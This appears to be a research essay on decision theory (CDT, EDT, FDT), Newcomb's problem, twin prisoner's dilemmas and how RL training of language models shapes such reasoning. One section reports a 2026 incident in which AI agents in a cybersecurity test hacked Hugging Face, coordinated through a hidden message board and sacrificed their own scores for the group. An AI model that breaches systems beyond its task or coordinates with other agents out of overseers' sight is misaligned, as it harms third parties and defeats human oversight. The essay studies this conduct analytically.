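A trainer might instead divide the team's reward according to how much each agent seems to have contributed. Anderson (2026) warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that this could encourage free-riding, false claims of credit and attempts to hide work from other agents. The agents are on the same team, but each gains by seeming to contribute more than the others.

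Pooling rewards makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has no payoff to share and the team's total is just what the agent earns. Training therefore still favours two-boxing if the predictor reads only the policy.

### Does pooled reward teach evidential reasoning?

Some people argue that the choice of reward builds a decision theory into training. On this view, rewarding an agent when its copies do well is an evidential way of assigning reward and produces a cooperative, EDT-like policy, while rewarding it only for its own result is causal and produces defection.

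Alex Mallen, who has argued that reward-seekers will probably follow CDT, replies that pooling changes the game but not the agent's decision theory. A CDT agent that receives the pooled reward x + y cooperates because cooperating causes its reward to rise. EDT and FDT also recommend cooperating, so training doesn't favor any of the three theories.

Mallen's reply is convincing for an agent that knows how the trainer computes its reward and aims at that reward. The case is different if the prompt describes the individual payoffs and tells the model to maximise its own points, while the trainer secretly rewards the combined points of the model and its copy. If the model reasons causally from the stated payoffs, it defects and gets a lower reward. If it reasons that its copy will probably choose as it does, it cooperates, so training reinforces that reasoning. But training would equally reinforce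 concern for the copy's points, or a plain habit of cooperating.

A commenter on the Kimi note expected training to favor evidential reasoning in practice. The commenter argued that if better multi-agent training discourages defection against copies, it probably also moves models away from CDT, because EDT, FDT and similar theories are the main reasons for cooperating that a language model has already learned. This would be the opposite of the effect of training on individual payoffs, which encourages CDT.

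Another commenter thought that commercial pressure would produce only "son-of-CDT", the decision procedure a CDT agent would choose to build into its successors. CDT recommends building in this procedure for the same reason that it recommends committing to one-boxing before the forecast. A company has causal reasons to make copies of its model cooperate with each other, but not with distant agents that nobody can influence. EDT may recommend cooperating with those agents too, if their choices are correlated with the model's. The commenter also suggested that a model could easily learn to consider each decision from its developer's perspective without adopting EDT or FDT.

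New problems could help separate these possibilities. An agent that had learned to value the team's total would cooperate even with a player certain to defect, because cooperating costs it one point and gives the other player two. An EDT agent that cared only about its own points would defect against both that player and a copy that it expected to match its choice only 70% of the time. Newcomb's problem has no teammate to help, so concern for others would give an agent no reason to take one box.

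### Sacrificing one's own score

The forum post on reward sacrifice suggests that habits learned from pooled reward may persist after the pooling stops. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked the AI company Hugging Face and coordinated through a hidden message board. Some gave up their own test scores to gain information for the group, although the test did not pool scores.

The post's explanation is that OpenAI had trained the agents with a shared reward. If each of five agents gets a reward equal to the number of correct answers in the group, an agent gains by giving up its own answer whenever this lets two others succeed. A CDT agent would do this during training, but not in a test that scored only its own answer. On this hypothesis, the agents kept doing in the test what had been rewarded in training.

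The evidence for shared reward is circumstantial. OpenAI has confirmed that it trains agents to communicate while working on the same task, and believes that some unplanned collaboration through side channels began when agents generalised from this training. Anderson reports that OpenAI also believes subagent training, in which agents learn to work under an orchestrating agent, was important in making agents defer to one another.

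A commenter on the post suggested that, with that kind of training, subagents rewarded when the orchestrator succeeds may learn to follow instructions they find in their surroundings, much as ants follow scent trails, without weighing the group's benefit at all. If this learned obedience is responsible, sacrifices should depend on instructions and pressure from other agents, whereas if shared reward is responsible, they should depend on how much an agent expects the group to gain. According to the commenter, an investigation by the evaluation group METR seems to contain examples of both kinds of behavior. Neither explanation requires an agent to treat its own choice as evidence of what its copies will do.

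## Whether ending up richer shows that a choice was rational

When a policy gradient trains an agent on Newcomb's problem and the predictor reads the agent's policy, the agent moves towards taking both boxes and its average reward falls. One could infer that training has made the agent less rational. Philosophers have debated a similar inference about human choosers since the 1970s. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis describes how one-boxers, who have their millions, taunt two-boxers, who have their thousands, with the question "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

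### The argument from riches

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, set out the argument on behalf of EDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes their steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem earn more on average than people who take both.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better.
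4. CDT therefore commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. Their argument also assumes that both sides want only money, so a two-boxer cannot say that they got something they valued more than the missing million.

Few people dispute the first three steps. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. People disagree about whether those averages show who chose well. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that the average return among people who take an act is the expected value that EDT assigns to it. A premise that rational people maximise this average would therefore assume that EDT is correct. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, and one explanation could be that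 they choose rationally and two-boxers don't. The inference fails if there is a better explanation.

### The causal reply

Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to get when they chose. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already concluded in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards people it expects to be irrational, irrational people will be rich. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, since their choice does not cause the reward.

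*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes a version by James Joyce that makes this easier to see. A wealthy psychologist stops you on Monday on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The Friday before, the psychologist predicted whether you would accept, and put a million dollars in your account that day if the prediction was that you would refuse. Refusing the bill now cannot change your balance.

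Wells supports the causal reply with a problem called Bluecomb. It has the same boxes as Newcomb's problem, but an observer fills the opaque box if the agent appears to have blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. One-boxers will be much richer, but only because the observer favours blue eyes. Each of them would have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for some property that one-boxers usually have and two-boxers usually lack. On this view, the predictor favours people with that property just as the observer favours people with blue eyes.

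As Wells notes, the two cases differ in that people in Bluecomb know their own eye colour. Their choice gives them no further evidence about it, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. The example therefore doesn't refute EDT, but it does show that a gap in wealth may have nothing to do with the quality of people's choices, so ending up richer doesn't by itself show that a choice was rational.

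Evidentialists have also attacked the claim about opportunity directly. In a Frankfurt case, someone makes a choice unaided, but a hidden controller would have stepped in if they had been about to choose differently. Advocates of these cases typically say the person had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed (*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, 2019) argues that anyone who accepts this cannot also say that two-boxers had no opportunity to get more than a thousand. A two-boxer could respond by rejecting that account of Frankfurt cases.

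Lewis hoped to find a reply that one-boxers would have to accept as well. If a predictor could make rational people poor under any theory of rationality, wealth would prove nothing on anyone's view. So Lewis imagined a predictor that changes sides and leaves a million only for people it expects to do whatever EDT counts as irrational. No such predictor is possible:

- Suppose EDT favours one box. Two-boxing is then the irrational act, so the predictor rewards two-boxing, and EDT favours two boxes after all.
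- Suppose EDT favours two boxes. The predictor then rewards one-boxing, so EDT favours one box.
- Suppose EDT is indifferent. The predictor then never leaves the million, so two-boxing is better by a thousand.

By EDT's standard, an agent has a reason to choose an act if it expects a large reward to go with that act. One-boxers can therefore deny, without contradicting themselves, that a predictor could knowingly enrich irrational agents. Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

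### Transparent boxes and the price of not looking

Lewis's proof covers only problems in which the agent knows, when choosing, which act the predictor rewards. EDT agents can still end up poor if they learn something before choosing. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see what is in both boxes. An EDT agent takes both whatever it sees, so an accurate predictor usually leaves it with $1,000. Agents that would take one box even on seeing a million usually find the million there. Greene notes that these agents can ask followers of both CDT and EDT why they aren't rich.

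Ahmed replies that an outcome is foreseeable only relative to what the agent knows. Someone who sees that a box is empty cannot foresee getting a million from it, whichever choice they make. By this standard, it doesn't count against EDT agents that they end up poor in the transparent version.

EDT agents will even pay to avoid seeing what is in the opaque box. Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the box for free but must pay a fee to choose without looking. An EDT agent knows that it will take both boxes if it looks, and that an accurate predictor will have foreseen this. If the predictor is 90% accurate, the agent expects $101,000 if it looks and $900,000 before the fee if it doesn't, so it will pay up to $799,000 not to look. This is strange behaviour, but an EDT agent that pays a small fee still ends up richer than a CDT agent.

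Transparent boxes also complicate the idea of an accurate predictor, because the prediction now influences the choice. Neal observes that someone who takes one box if they see it is empty, and both if they see it is full, will make every prediction wrong, while doing the opposite will make every prediction right.

### Arntzenius's bets

Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in which CDT agents earn more than EDT agents. *Why ain'cha rich?*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, gives the figures. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor announces whether the bet will win.

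| | Bet on the Yankees | Bet on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the bet will win | +$1 | +$2 |
| Told that the bet will lose | −$2 | −$1 |
| Average over all games | +$0.70 | −$0.70 |

After either announcement, EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox, because that bet then looks better by a dollar. CDT recommends betting on the Yankees, because the bet has no effect on who wins and the Yankees usually win. Over many games, the CDT agent gains an average of 70 cents per bet, and the EDT agent loses the same amount.

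Ahmed and Price argue that the case is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's work on when someone can coherently believe that an act affects the past. They also argue that it averages over the wrong population of bets. Ahmed's standard of foreseeability suggests that an agent that has heard "your bet will win" should look only at bets with that announcement, and among those the Red Sox pay more.

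Schwarz accepts that EDT does better by this standard, but asks why anyone should adopt the standard. The standard measures a choice by its average return given the agent's information, which is how EDT already evaluates choices.

The table has the same pattern as Newcomb's problem, with the sides reversed. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing pays $1,000 more for any fixed contents of the opaque box, but one-boxers do better on average. In the betting case, EDT's defenders fix the announcement and disregard the overall average. They have a principled reason to treat the cases differently, because the agent knows the announcement but not what is in the box. Causal decision theorists instead fix whatever the agent cannot affect.

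### Equal opportunities

Wells set out to find a problem in which EDT agents do worse even though everyone has the same opportunities. In this problem, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying is foolish because it doesn't change what is in the box. On average, taking the box for free earns $1,000 and paying for it loses $2,000.

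Wells then adds a light and a predictor. After the coin toss, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box. If the box holds the cheque and the predictor forecasts that the agent will take it for free, the light goes on. If the box holds the bill and the predictor forecasts that the agent will buy it, the light stays off. In the other two cases, another coin toss decides whether the light goes on. The agent can look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

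If the predictor is perfect, an EDT agent that has looked at the light calculates these expected values:

| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | +$3,000 | +$2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

When the light is on, for example, buying the box means that the predictor forecast a purchase, and under that forecast the light can be on only if the box holds the cheque. Taking the box for free carries a one-in-three chance that it holds the bill. Buying therefore looks better by $333, and the same is true when the light is off.

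Before it looks at the light, the EDT agent would much rather take the box for free, but it knows that it will buy if it looks. It therefore pays $2,000 not to look, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free whatever it sees, and gains $1,000 on average. The first coin toss gives both agents the same odds, so Wells concludes that the gap between their results reflects the quality of their decisions.

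The EDT agent would do just as well as the CDT agent if it could commit to looking at the light and then taking the box for free. Some philosophers hold that a theory is not at fault if its followers do badly only because they cannot commit in this way. Wells answers that the CDT agent cannot do so either and still earns more.

Ahmed's reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), argues that Wells's example could describe four different decision problems, and that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. Weatherson reads Ahmed as objecting that the two agents start with different evidence, because each knows which theory it will follow after seeing the light. Weatherson points out that this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent expects an empty box and an EDT agent expects a full one. If this difference makes Wells's comparison unfair,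 it makes the original argument for one-boxing unfair too. That is a strong answer to anyone who uses the original argument, but it leaves open whether either comparison is fair.

### A game that punishes informative choices

Weatherson offers a case that avoids this complaint. A fair coin lands, and only the chooser sees the result. The chooser publicly plays Up or Down, and a demon then guesses how the coin landed. The demon has already predicted the chooser's strategy, so it can sometimes work out the answer from the play. The chooser's payoffs are:

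| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, plays Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, plays Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, plays Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, plays Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone plays Up. After tails, an EDT agent reasons that if it plays Down, the demon probably predicted this and will correctly guess tails, which pays 44. If it plays Up, the demon probably predicted Up for both results, learns nothing from the play and guesses at random, which pays 34 on average. So the agent plays Down. But playing Down only after tails makes Up reveal heads, so after heads the agent gets 40 rather than an even chance of 400. It averages 42 over both results, whereas an agent that always plays Up averages 127.

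Causal decision theorists disagree about what to do after tails, because neither act is better under both predictions. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT recommends Up, so its followers earn far more than EDT agents. Weatherson doesn't treat this as a victory for Gallow's theory, because which group ends up richer depends on a prize that neither group considers when choosing after tails, the only choice on which they differ. If that prize were any positive number below 60 instead of 400, the EDT agents would earn more. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT cannot consistently argue that a choice is rational because people who make it end up richer, and leaves open whether people who evaluate whole strategies can.

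### Making success the test

Greene defends an argument from riches, but not in support of EDT. Poor abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can keep people from getting what they want, and Greene finds it odd to add rationality to the list. If people differ only in how they make decisions, the ones who tend to do best should count as the most rational. Greene calls theories built on this idea "success-first".

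To apply this test, we have to decide what to vary. If an imagined experiment varies the act and holds fixed everything that the act does not cause, two-boxing earns $1,000 more, whether or not the boxes are transparent. If the experiment instead varies the decision theory that people follow, the predictor responds to the difference, so followers of a theory that recommends one-boxing tend to get the million, again in both versions. Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is mainly about which of these experiments matters. In the smoking lesion problem, neither the act nor the theory affects who has the lesion, so both experiments favour smoking.

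Greene's test gives the causal theorist's answer in Bluecomb too. A person's decision theory has no effect on their eye colour, so an experiment that varied only the theory would not change the observer's judgement, and two-boxers would earn more. Newcomb's problem is different if the person's decision theory helps cause the prediction. Wells's brain scan is harder to classify, because it is like Newcomb's problem if the scanned property results from how the person makes decisions, but more like the lesion if the property came first and shaped how they make decisions.

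Greene also rejects the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality. It rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever theory they follow. Greene accepts that a test would be unfair if the rewards depended on the theory itself. We would learn nothing about CDT if a demon killed everyone who followed it, just as we would learn nothing about a drug if someone poisoned the patients in its trial.

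The success-first theories that Greene examines all have problems. Edward McClennen's "resolute choosers" stick to their plans, so they take one box only if they heard about the prediction early enough to make a plan. Christopher Meacham's theory recommends the strategy that agents would have chosen before they had any evidence. But if strategies are judged by their causal effects, the recommendation depends on how likely the agents thought it was, before they had any evidence, that the prediction was still to come, and it is unclear what that probability should be. Greene suggests that FDT may avoid this difficulty, and suspects that no theory does best in every fair problem.

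### Claims that functional decision theory wins

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents outperform CDT and EDT agents. Schwarz disputes this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one example, someone can pay $1 to stop a blackmailer from ruining them. FDT tells them to refuse, because a blackmailer who had predicted a refusal would probably have left them alone. Schwarz replies that they are already facing the threat, and among people who face it, those who pay do much better. FDT agents do better only in that they face fewer threats.

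Schwarz accepts that it can make sense to count that benefit. The question is then which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to get the most utility over its lifetime. But the answer depends on the environment, and FDT would be a poor choice in a world where someone punished agents for using it. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such worlds by limiting their claim to problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. Greene's fairness requirement also excludes them.

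Another of Schwarz's cases is harder to dismiss as deliberate punishment. Someone knows that having children would make their life miserable, but has reason to believe that their father followed FDT and faced exactly the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, and they would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, and their life goes much worse than a CDT agent's would in the same position. A defender could reply that the case falls outside the claim because the outcome depends partly on the father's decision. But FDT treats both decisions as the output of one function, so it isn't obvious that a defender can separate them here.

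### Who counts as facing the same choice

All these arguments compare people who supposedly face the same choice, and the two sides disagree about what makes it the same. Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. They agree to judge a choice by how it would pay over many repetitions. With a predictor that is 90% accurate, the box will be full about 90% of the time for someone who keeps one-boxing, and about 10% of the time for someone who keeps two-boxing. With Newcomb's original prizes, the average payoffs are:

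| | Box full 90% of the time | Box full 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares what each chooser earns in their own long run, which is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Chloe thinks it is fair to compare them only in the same long run, where two-boxing always earns $1,000 more.

Chloe's rule seems to count both choices as irrational in problems such as Death in Damascus, where the man would usually have done better in the city he didn't pick. In Gallow's conversation, Chloe eventually gives up this rule too and decides that a rational choice is one that creates wealth, rather than one that people tend to be wealthy after making.

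Schwarz describes the alternatives more generally. Two people might face the same choice if they share all the relevant facts outside their control, or if they have the same information, or if a single general description of the problem fits them both. Each standard gives different results:

| What the people compared must share | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version |
|---|---|---|
| Facts outside their control, including what is in the box | two-boxers do better | two-boxers do better |
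| Information at the time of choice | one-boxers do better | two-boxers do better |
| A general description of the problem | one-boxers do better | one-boxers do better |

Schwarz prefers the first standard, Ahmed the second, and defenders of FDT something like the third. Schwarz admits to having no argument for the first that would persuade the others, and thinks they have none for theirs either. On this view, using riches to show that a choice was rational is always circular.

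Comparing whole theories also requires a range of problems and a weight for each. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often claim one theory outperforms another without saying what they are measuring. Sjölander's own measure is how well people would do if someone imposed a single theory on a whole population, for example through education. This is much clearer, but in Newcomb's problem the result still depends on when people learn the theory. They gain a million if they learn to one-box before the predictor examines them, but lose a thousand if they learn it afterwards.

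### Predictors that someone could build

Neal tries to settle the question by describing predictors in realistic detail. A predictor could sort people into categories and use records of what others in each category did. In a story Neal takes from another paper, an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She takes both boxes, gets $1,000 and jokes that one-boxing would have left her with nothing. The story seems meant to mock her, but Neal argues that she is right. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out that the oracle left the opaque box empty, much as if she could see inside it.

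The story becomes a genuine Newcomb problem if she doesn't know what other philosophy students choose and considers herself a typical one. Her choice is then evidence of what the others do, and so of what is in the box. Neal argues that she should still take both boxes. Seeing how the predictor works makes his argument more persuasive, because the box's contents depend on records of other people's past choices.

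Neal also shows how a predictor can be accurate across a population without giving each person a reason to take one box. Suppose half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart, but cannot foresee individual random choices, fills the box only for the first group and is right 80% of the time. One-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers belong to the first group. But anyone who knows which group they are in can work out whether their box is full, and would get another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

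A determined one-boxer could accept all of Neal's examples in which people don't know their group. One-boxers already agree that their choice cannot change what is in the box, and in Neal's realistic problems they would still leave richer on average than two-boxers. Neal's case for two-boxing therefore relies on causal intuitions that concrete detail strengthens, and does not establish a neutral standard of success.

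### Why a training curve cannot settle the dispute

Gallow's table of average payoffs also describes training against a predictor that reads only the policy. The first column applies to an agent that takes one box 90% of the time, and the second to an agent that takes one box 10% of the time. Each update compares acts within a column, where two-boxing always earns $1,000 more than one-boxing. As training moves the agent from the first column to the second, its average reward falls from $900,100 to $100,900.

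A causal decision theorist can say that each update improved the agent's choice and that the average fell because the predictor left less money. Someone who evaluates whole policies can say that the agent threw away $799,200 per round. Both could have predicted the figures from the description of the problem. Wells likewise argues that nobody needs an experiment to learn that human one-boxers end up richer.

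Such a training run is therefore not evidence that two-boxing is rational, because treating it as evidence assumes that only comparisons within a column matter. Treating the falling average as evidence that two-boxing is irrational assumes that comparisons between columns matter too. An evolution strategy that made the agent more likely to one-box would not show which choice is rational either, because it compares whole policies from the start.

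The falling average doesn't even clearly favour EDT, since an EDT agent that knew its own policy would also take both boxes. The average measures how good a policy is to have, which is closer to what Greene and the defenders of FDT care about.

### What a designer might want

A designer could reply that in practice they want an agent that does well, and needn't ask whether each of its acts is rational. Causal decision theorists can largely agree. Schwarz says that anyone who could choose how to make decisions before the prediction should choose to one-box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, under CDT, it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational. It distinguishes judging an act given the present circumstances from judging it together with the preparation that led to those circumstances. A designer who follows CDT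 can therefore have good reason to build an agent that doesn't follow it.

This reply is strong, because the designer chooses a policy and the environment then responds to it. It justifies training methods that take the environment's response into account, whichever side is right about rationality. But it works only if the designer acts before the predictor does. If the predictor studied last year's model and has already filled the box, a designer who now builds a one-boxing successor loses $1,000. Greene makes a related point about predictions made before an agent exists. The agent's decision theory can't influence such a prediction, so an experiment on these cases would test whatever produced the agent. Designers want to know the result of that test, but it doesn't answer the philosopher's question.

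A designer must also consider which problems the agent will meet. In Weatherson's game, always playing Up earns 127 when the large prize is 400. If that prize were 40, always playing Up would earn 37 and EDT's strategy would earn 42. A designer who knew the payoffs could pick the better strategy without giving the agent either theory. If the agent will face many unfamiliar problems, the designer needs a more general method, and the best one depends on how common each kind of problem is.

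Changing what the agent wants may be easier than changing how it decides. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others, so that it cooperates with its twin, and might also give it enough pride to refuse blackmail. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz considers this harmless because people almost never face that problem, but that is less safe to assume for software that others can copy and run in advance.

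## Why two-boxing in training does not identify causal decision theory

An agent that defects against its copies after training acts as CDT recommends, but it could instead be following EDT with some knowledge of its own policy. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it doesn't need to know much about its policy. Training cannot favour one kind of agent over the other while they act alike.

### When an evidential reasoner defects against its copy

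In the twin dilemma, the agent's reward is 2y − x, where x is 1 if the agent cooperates, y is 1 if its copy cooperates, and each is 0 otherwise. Each cooperates independently with probability p. An EDT agent that is unsure of p treats its own act as evidence about p, so if it cooperates, it considers a high p more likely, and therefore also considers its copy more likely to cooperate.

Let m be the agent's average estimate of p before it acts. By Bayes' rule, the copy cooperates with probability m + Var(p)/m if the agent cooperates, and m − Var(p)/(1 − m) if it defects. The difference between the two is

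r = Var(p) / (m(1 − m)) = Var(p) / Var(x).

The ratio r is the share of the agent's uncertainty about its act that comes from not knowing p. The rest comes from the random draw. The same ratio describes pooled runs from several policies, but here p varies only in the agent's beliefs. Cooperating loses the agent one point and raises the benefit it expects from the copy by 2r. By EDT's standard, cooperating is therefore better by 2r − 1 points, so an EDT agent cooperates only if r is above one half.

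*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* applies this rule to four possible beliefs. The figures below assume an average estimate of one half:

| Belief about p | r | Copy cooperates, if I do | Copy cooperates, if I defect | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0 or 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Known exactly | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
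| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1/3 | 67% | 33% | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Jeffreys prior | 1/2 | 75% | 25% | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the first belief, the copy makes the same choice as the model, so EDT cooperates. A model that has run experiments on its own weights could hold the second belief, and then EDT defects. EDT also defects if every value of p seems equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, a standard way to express ignorance about a probability, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, and makes EDT indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

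A model may not be able to find p by introspection. The Kimi note compares this to estimating how often you play paper in rock-paper-scissors. But a few records of past behaviour are enough to change EDT's recommendation. For an agent that starts with the Jeffreys prior, r is 1/3 after it sees one of its earlier choices and 1/12 after it sees ten.

Training in this game therefore penalises only some evidential reasoners, such as those that believe their policy is nearly deterministic. An evidential reasoner with a uniform belief already defects and earns as much as a CDT agent. Even fewer are penalised when the reward for defecting alone is higher. If a lone defector gets 10 points instead of 2, as in some of Kimi's training games, an EDT agent with an average estimate of one half cooperates only if r is above 5/6.

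With Newcomb's original prizes, EDT takes one box whenever r is above 0.001, provided the predictor reads only the policy. An EDT agent that starts with a uniform belief about its policy would have to see about a thousand of its own choices before it switched to two boxes. Two-boxing for those prizes is therefore much better evidence against EDT than defecting in the twin dilemma, unless the agent knows its policy very precisely.

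### The tickle defence

The tickle defence reconciles EDT with CDT in the smoking lesion by appealing to a desire that the agent can feel before choosing. Newcomb's problem has no obvious equivalent of this desire, so the philosopher Ellery Eells proposed a "metatickle", the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires.

Eells reasons that some feature of the agent must influence both its choice and the prediction. If the agent is rational, this common cause can affect the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires already has all the evidence its choice could provide about what is in the opaque box. Given what it knows, the choice and the contents are independent, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

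Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, reviews the main objections. David Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge, but thought decision theory should also apply to agents who fall short of this. An agent's choices may have causes besides its beliefs and desires, or the agent may be unable to tell how strong a desire is until it acts on it. Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since it requires agents to weigh every relevant causal relationship, and that a fair comparison uses the best version of each theory. That is reasonable, but Lewis's objection still matters for predicting what a trained model will do, because a model with limited self-knowledge may not have the metatickle.

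Brian Skyrms raised a different problem. An EDT agent may never finish acquiring the self-knowledge that Eells describes. In his model of deliberation, the agent gradually becomes more confident that it will choose whichever act currently looks better. The evidential link between the act and the box's contents weakens as the agent approaches certainty about its choice.

For example, suppose the boxes hold 5 and 10, and let z be the agent's current probability that it will take one box. Suppose also that the probability of a full box is 3.2z(1 − z) higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, so the gap is 0.8 when z is one half. One-boxing looks better when the gap is above 0.5, which happens when z is between about 0.19 and 0.81. An agent that starts in this range becomes more confident of one-boxing until z reaches 0.81, where the two acts look equally good and deliberation stops. An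 agent that starts below 0.19 ends up certain of two-boxing. Whether EDT and CDT agree therefore depends on the starting point.

### How further deliberation could bring EDT and CDT together

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule that the agent becomes more confident of choosing whichever act looks better, but changes how the evidential link weakens. In Skyrms's model, the link depends on how certain the agent is of its choice, so it can survive if the agent remains undecided. In Huttegger's model, the link keeps weakening as the agent keeps learning about its own attitudes, even when the two acts look equally good.

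In the example, an agent at 0.81 would keep deliberating. Once the gap fell below 0.5, two-boxing would look better and the agent's confidence in one-boxing would start to fall. Since the gap never grows back, the agent would eventually become certain that it will take both boxes. Huttegger shows that this happens from almost any starting point, and that weakening the link slightly more restarts deliberation at Skyrms's resting point.

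This result depends on the agent being able to learn nearly everything that links its choice to the prediction. Huttegger accepts that this condition can fail. If factors hidden from the agent influence its choice and the predictor knows about them, the link may stay strong enough for EDT to take one box. Such an agent lacks what Huttegger calls integrity, which requires its choice to depend only on its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule it endorses. The two theories can still agree if the remaining link is too weak to make one-boxing worth giving up the smaller prize.

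A language model could easily be in the position that Huttegger treats as exceptional. Someone who runs it a thousand times on a prompt may be able to estimate its probability of one-boxing more accurately than the model can. Its written reasoning gives it some evidence about itself, since a line of thought that favours cooperation suggests that its copies will think similarly. But the model may lack information about how often it reasons that way. Deliberation could therefore lead some evidential models to two-box and leave others one-boxing, depending on how much they can learn about themselves.

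### CDT, or EDT that already knows the policy

The tickle defence gives a second way to describe policy-gradient training. Every run in a batch comes from one policy, so the comparison between acts already takes the policy into account. Some commenters on the Kimi note called the result CDT, while another called it EDT with a tickle defence. One participant suspected the disagreement was mostly about words.

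In ordinary training, "CDT" and "EDT that already knows the policy" predict the same updates, so two-boxing does not distinguish them. Their predictions differ when copies share a random seed. Training then favours cooperation, as only the EDT description predicts, even though neither copy's act affects the other's. The EDT description is therefore more accurate for the update rule, which averages the rewards that followed each act regardless of what caused them.

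A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly wrote that the usual lack of correlation between sampled acts and the environment is not a fundamental connection with CDT.

One participant in the Kimi discussion suggested removing the tickle by showing each instance a random string before the prediction, so that different instances would have different probabilities of one-boxing. Another replied that training would still favour two-boxing. Among runs that saw the same string, two-boxing earns 5 more reward in the version with boxes of 5 and 10. The second participant assumed that the network could learn a separate response to each string, but the result holds without that assumption. The expected update is −5 times the gradient of the average probability of one-boxing across strings, so small steps lower that average even if the network uses the same weights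 for every string.

Neither description settles how the agent itself reasons, since the model producing the runs may have no idea what p is.

### Why FDT might also recommend defection

Even an FDT agent might defect in Kimi's training games. One commenter on the Kimi note, who generally prefers FDT, thought FDT probably ought to recommend defection there, and others agreed. The argument depends on treating the agent's score relative to the group as its real payoff.

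Take a large group in which a share q of the runs cooperate. A run scores 2q − x against the others, and the group's average score is q. After subtracting the average, its relative score is

(2q − x) − q = q − x.

Universal cooperation and universal defection both give every run a relative score of zero, so the copies cannot all gain by cooperating. Let f be the share of the group whose choices follow the agent's decision function. Switching that function from defection to cooperation raises q by f and takes one point from the agent, so its relative score changes by f − 1, which is never positive. FDT is indifferent if every run follows the function, and recommends defection if any run might not.

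Under the payoffs stated in the prompt, the same switch changes the agent's score by 2f − 1, so FDT recommends cooperation when f is above one half. The argument for defection therefore applies only to an agent that aims at its relative score. Subtracting the average doesn't change the expected update, but it changes the best choice for an agent that wants a high relative score. One commenter suggested repeating the experiment with a full explanation of the scoring in the prompt. A model that cooperated for the stated points and defected for relative score might be using FDT in both cases.

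A less convincing argument for defection comes from the Redwood commenter, who suggested that an AI aware of its situation could use FDT to maximise reward and still defect in training, because its acts there give it no evidence about the environment. That is a reason for an EDT agent to defect, but an FDT agent chooses the policy, and its copy's policy changes with it even if each copy draws its act separately.

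### What a separating test must vary

MacDermott and colleagues compare decision theories using mechanised causal graphs, which show where these procedures differ. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the act, the prediction and the payoff. For each of these variables, a mechanised graph adds a node for whatever sets its probabilities. For the act, this is the agent's decision rule, which is equivalent to its policy in a problem with one decision. Two paths run from the rule to the payoff, one through the act and the other through the predictor's method and the prediction.

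EDT conditions on the act, which is evidence about the rule and therefore about the prediction. CDT intervenes on the act, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act is not evidence about the prediction. FDT intervenes on the rule, which changes both the act and the prediction. In the twin dilemma, FDT also treats the twin's rule as a consequence of the agent's, whereas in a physical causal graph the two rules are separate and have a common source.

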